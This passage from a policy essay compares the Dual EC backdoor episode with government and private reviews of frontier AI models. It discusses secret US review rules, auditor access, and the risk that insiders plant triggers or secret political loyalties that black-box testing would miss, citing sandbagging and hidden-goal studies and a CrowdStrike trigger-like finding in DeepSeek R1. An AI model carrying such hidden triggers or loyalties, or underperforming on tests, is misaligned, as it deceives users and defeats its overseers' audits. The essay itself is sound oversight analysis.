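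| NSA and other agencies, under the June order | No | Up to 30 days before trusted partners; other terms secret | Hacking ability |
| CAISSI | No | Some models before release; terms undisclosed | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons |
| European Commission | Yes | May request the model and its source code | Compliance with the AI Act, and large-scale risks |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | Some models before release, including versions without safeguards | Dangerous abilities and the strength of safeguards |
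| Private auditors | No | Usually queries only | Whatever the developer agrees to |

### Reliance on the supplier

NIST lacked the expertise to judge Dual EC for itself. CAISSI has more relevant expertise but little money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts CAISSI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has also lacked steady leadership. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now acting director.

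NIST has some experience with planted triggers. From 2019 it ran public tests of back-door detectors for TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence agencies' research arm. The UK AI Security Institute has experience too, since most of the people who ran the sandbagging game worked there.

A reviewer who knows how triggers work still needs to know how the model was made, and that information comes from the developer. Someone who can only query the model has to take the company's word for what training data it used and whether the version being tested is the one customers will get.

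In 2014, the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology suggested that NIST could check the NSA's advice with its own staff or by consulting the wider cryptographic community. The second option is much harder with AI, because outside researchers cannot examine a model that its developer keeps private.

### Secret rules and unpublished results

NIST kept poor records on Dual EC, but it published the algorithm. The public can see neither the weights of the leading American AI models nor the government's rules for reviewing those models.

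In September 2026 the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain those rules. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, says the group wanted to know what the framework contains, which companies take part, and what law authorises it. On 30 October the government refused to release anything, despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

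Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's list of the 30 withheld records, which total 60 pages. One is the seven-page framework itself. Another is a draft executive order that the government cites on legal authority. The other 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a model early. The government said that releasing classified material could gravely damage national security, and that the partners' names came from the companies' confidential customer lists. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these justifications.

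Some secrecy is reasonable, because a developer who knew the test questions could train a model to answer them, and detailed questions about hacking might help criminals. These are good reasons to hide the tests but weaker reasons to hide the system's legal basis. The White House has defended secrecy more broadly. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued* quotes a spokesperson as saying that just because information is unclassified "doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast" it.

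CAISI used to publish some of its findings. In June, officials told it to pause public reports on models while agencies put the order into effect, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Associated Press found in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

Private audits can involve secrecy too. METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had required the right to approve METR's report on GPT-5, because METR had seen sensitive information. In Europe, companies that follow the code send the Commission a detailed report on each model's risks, but the public gets at most a summary.

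### Criticism with nowhere to go

Ferguson could tell the X9 committee exactly what was wrong with Dual EC because he understood the design. Critics of the US framework cannot do the same because they do not know what is in it. Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026) reports that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish it. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* describes a similar complaint from companies, and fears that firms left out of the briefings will not volunteer for a process they know so little about.

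Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters to the UK AI Security Institute, which depends on that sharing. Axios could not establish whether a foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

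CAISSI's work on testing methods is more open. On 24 November it published a draft guide, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and gave the public 90 days to comment, twice as long as NIST allowed for the 2005 draft containing Dual EC. The guide is about "uplift", or how much AI adds to what people can do, so comments on it are unlikely to settle how to look for hidden behaviour. After the Dual EC affair, NIST promised to answer every comment on cryptographic standards. Extending that promise to AI testing would be a simple improvement.

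The EU was more open when it wrote its code. About a thousand people and organisations took part, and the drafters published several versions along the way. This gave critics a specific text to respond to, which the X9 process largely failed to do.

### What passing a test means

Certification helped Dual EC spread, because buyers could take a certificate as proof that a product was safe. AI models have no equivalent certificate, but customers might treat a government review as one. In July, Google said publicly that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model.

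A test of hacking ability reveals very little about planted triggers. Customers are more likely to misunderstand a result when the tests are secret, because they cannot see what the reviewers left out.

The US review also excludes some models. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the review covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, and it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". A company that builds a product on an open model therefore gets no assurance from it.

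### The question reviewers ask

NIST should have asked whether Dual EC's design could contain a back door, instead of asking whether it believed there was one. Similarly, a reviewer of an AI model could ask whether an insider could have planted a trigger unnoticed. A reviewer can make progress on that question without finding a trigger, because the answer depends on the developer's data records, access rules and approval procedures.

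Most reviewers instead ask what a model could help people do. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that NIST's tests focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks. The EU code singles out weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The June order mentions insider risk once, in a list of protections for the models that companies share with the government.

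A few existing rules come closer to the subject:

- In June 2025 the US Commerce Department told the centre that is now CAISSI to assess AI systems from adversary countries, including for back doors. It gave no matching instruction for American models.
- In July 2025 Trump issued an order on models that federal agencies buy. Their developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments that users neither ask for nor can readily see. The order addresses political bias in general, and agencies enforce it through contracts.
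- The EU code's measures against insider threats include checking training data for signs of tampering. They belong to a set of security rules aimed mainly at theft and unauthorised access.
- The AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to guard against poisoned data where appropriate. The Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the rules for such systems.

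None of these rules clearly requires an outsider to search a frontier model for a trigger that its own developer's staff might have planted.

Published evaluations occasionally look for something similar to a planted trigger. Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 describes a search for hidden goals, and METR later reviewed the company's analysis of whether that model might commit sabotage. Both focused mainly on goals a model might develop by itself.

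In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported behaviour resembling a trigger in DeepSeek R1. In its tests, the model wrote insecure code in response to 19% of ordinary requests, but 27% of those that mentioned an industrial system in Tibet, a politically sensitive subject in China. CrowdStrike thought this was probably an accidental effect of training. Its researchers could measure the behaviour because DeepSeek had published the weights, but they could not establish intent without seeing how the company made the model.

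### When the tester has an interest in the result

The NSA had a reason to weaken the standard it was helping NIST write. A government that tests AI models might also want to influence them. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman argue in an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation that US agencies have good reason to check models for loyalty to a foreign state or an AI company, but little incentive to check for loyalty to the president or another executive branch official.

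The executive branch can also pressure developers. Dillingham and colleagues point out that in 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies. Other departments control export licences for chips and can bring antitrust cases. A company might slant its model without being asked, hoping for faster approval or a better contract.

There is good evidence that the government uses this kind of power. It forced Anthropic's models off the market in June, and it openly used its 2025 purchasing order to try to shape how models discuss politics. But no public evidence shows that a US official has asked a developer to plant a trigger or a secret loyalty, or that a developer has planted either to please an official.

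Dillingham and colleagues' main precedent is the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies over posts it considered misinformation. An appeals court found that the White House had unconstitutionally coerced the companies. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling because the plaintiffs lacked standing, so it never decided whether the pressure was lawful.

CAISI has become less independent. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, says the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Some critics told the Associated Press that political considerations could now alter or mute the centre's findings, while others thought the move might bring it more attention and money. Nobody has shown that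 the White House changed a finding, but outsiders would have trouble noticing such a change while the centre publishes nothing.

Testing a model gives the government less power than the NSA had as the supplier of Dual EC, because an official who can only query a finished model cannot plant anything in it without help from an insider at the developer. The more realistic danger in the review itself is that officials who knew a model was loyal to their own side would choose not to report it.

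### Stronger audits and the objections to them

Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to create its own technical team, perhaps by reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, an advisory agency it closed in 1995. The team would test the models the government uses and report to Congress. In the meantime, they want independent researchers to audit commercial models, since many officials use the same ones as the public. If an official wanted a company to build a secret loyalty into a model, the company could then reply that auditors would detect it. Auditors have often missed planted behaviour, so that claim is too optimistic, but even a moderate chance of discovery might deter an official.

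The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also calls for verifiable evidence to replace "institutional faith". Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, and that auditors should also get the model's weights and documents about how the developer made it. In January 2026 the nonprofit AVERI proposed four levels of assurance, ranging from an audit of limited length to continuous checking that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. An insider plot calls for a level near the top, because the insider may be the person answering the auditor's questions.

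Developers have two main reasons to resist giving auditors deeper access. If an auditor takes away a copy of the weights, thieves have another place to steal them from. Training methods and data are also trade secrets, and an auditor may work for several competitors. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work on the developer's premises, or run their tests on its computers without being able to copy the weights. Contracts can restrict what auditors reveal about trade secrets, but METR's experience with OpenAI shows that such restrictions can also give a developer control over what the public reads.

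In June 2026, under government pressure, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. It said it did not want "this kind of government access process" to become permanent, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). But it has also asked policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support. It therefore objected to letting officials choose its customers, not to government testing in general.

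It also matters who pays the auditor. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts while earning about $52 million a year from the company, roughly half of it for consulting. An AI auditor that depends on a developer for both fees and access would have a similar reason to avoid awkward findings. A public fund or a regulator could pay instead, but a government-funded auditor would be poorly placed to look for a model's loyalties to that government.

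In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required annual outside audits for the largest models, but the governor vetoed it. The law the state adopted in 2025 requires the largest developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but does not require them to use any.

### How a model differs from a standard

No government requires companies to use a particular AI model. Makers of products with Dual EC had to include the NSA's points if they wanted government certification, but a customer who distrusts one AI model can switch to another. Customers can also give several models the same task and compare the answers, which might expose a bias in one of them. Competition also gives developers a reason to look for faults in rival products. These advantages are limited because government offices rely on the same handful of companies.

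The reviewers are also more independent of one another than the three organisations that published Dual EC, which all worked from the same draft. The Commission does not need the US government's permission to investigate a model, and the UK AI Security Institute can design its own tests. But if they all rely on the developer's account of its training, a false statement from one insider could mislead every reviewer.

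NIST recommended Dual EC in its standard for more than seven years, while developers often replace an AI model within months. Frequent replacement can end the usefulness of a trigger that does not carry over to the next version, but it also means reviewers have to start again with each new model. Under the June order, reviewers have at most 30 days before trusted partners receive the model.

Anyone could check Shumow and Ferguson's argument against the published standard, but a reviewer who finds something suspicious in a closed model cannot publish the weights for others to examine. Independent researchers can do such checks on open models, which the US framework leaves out.
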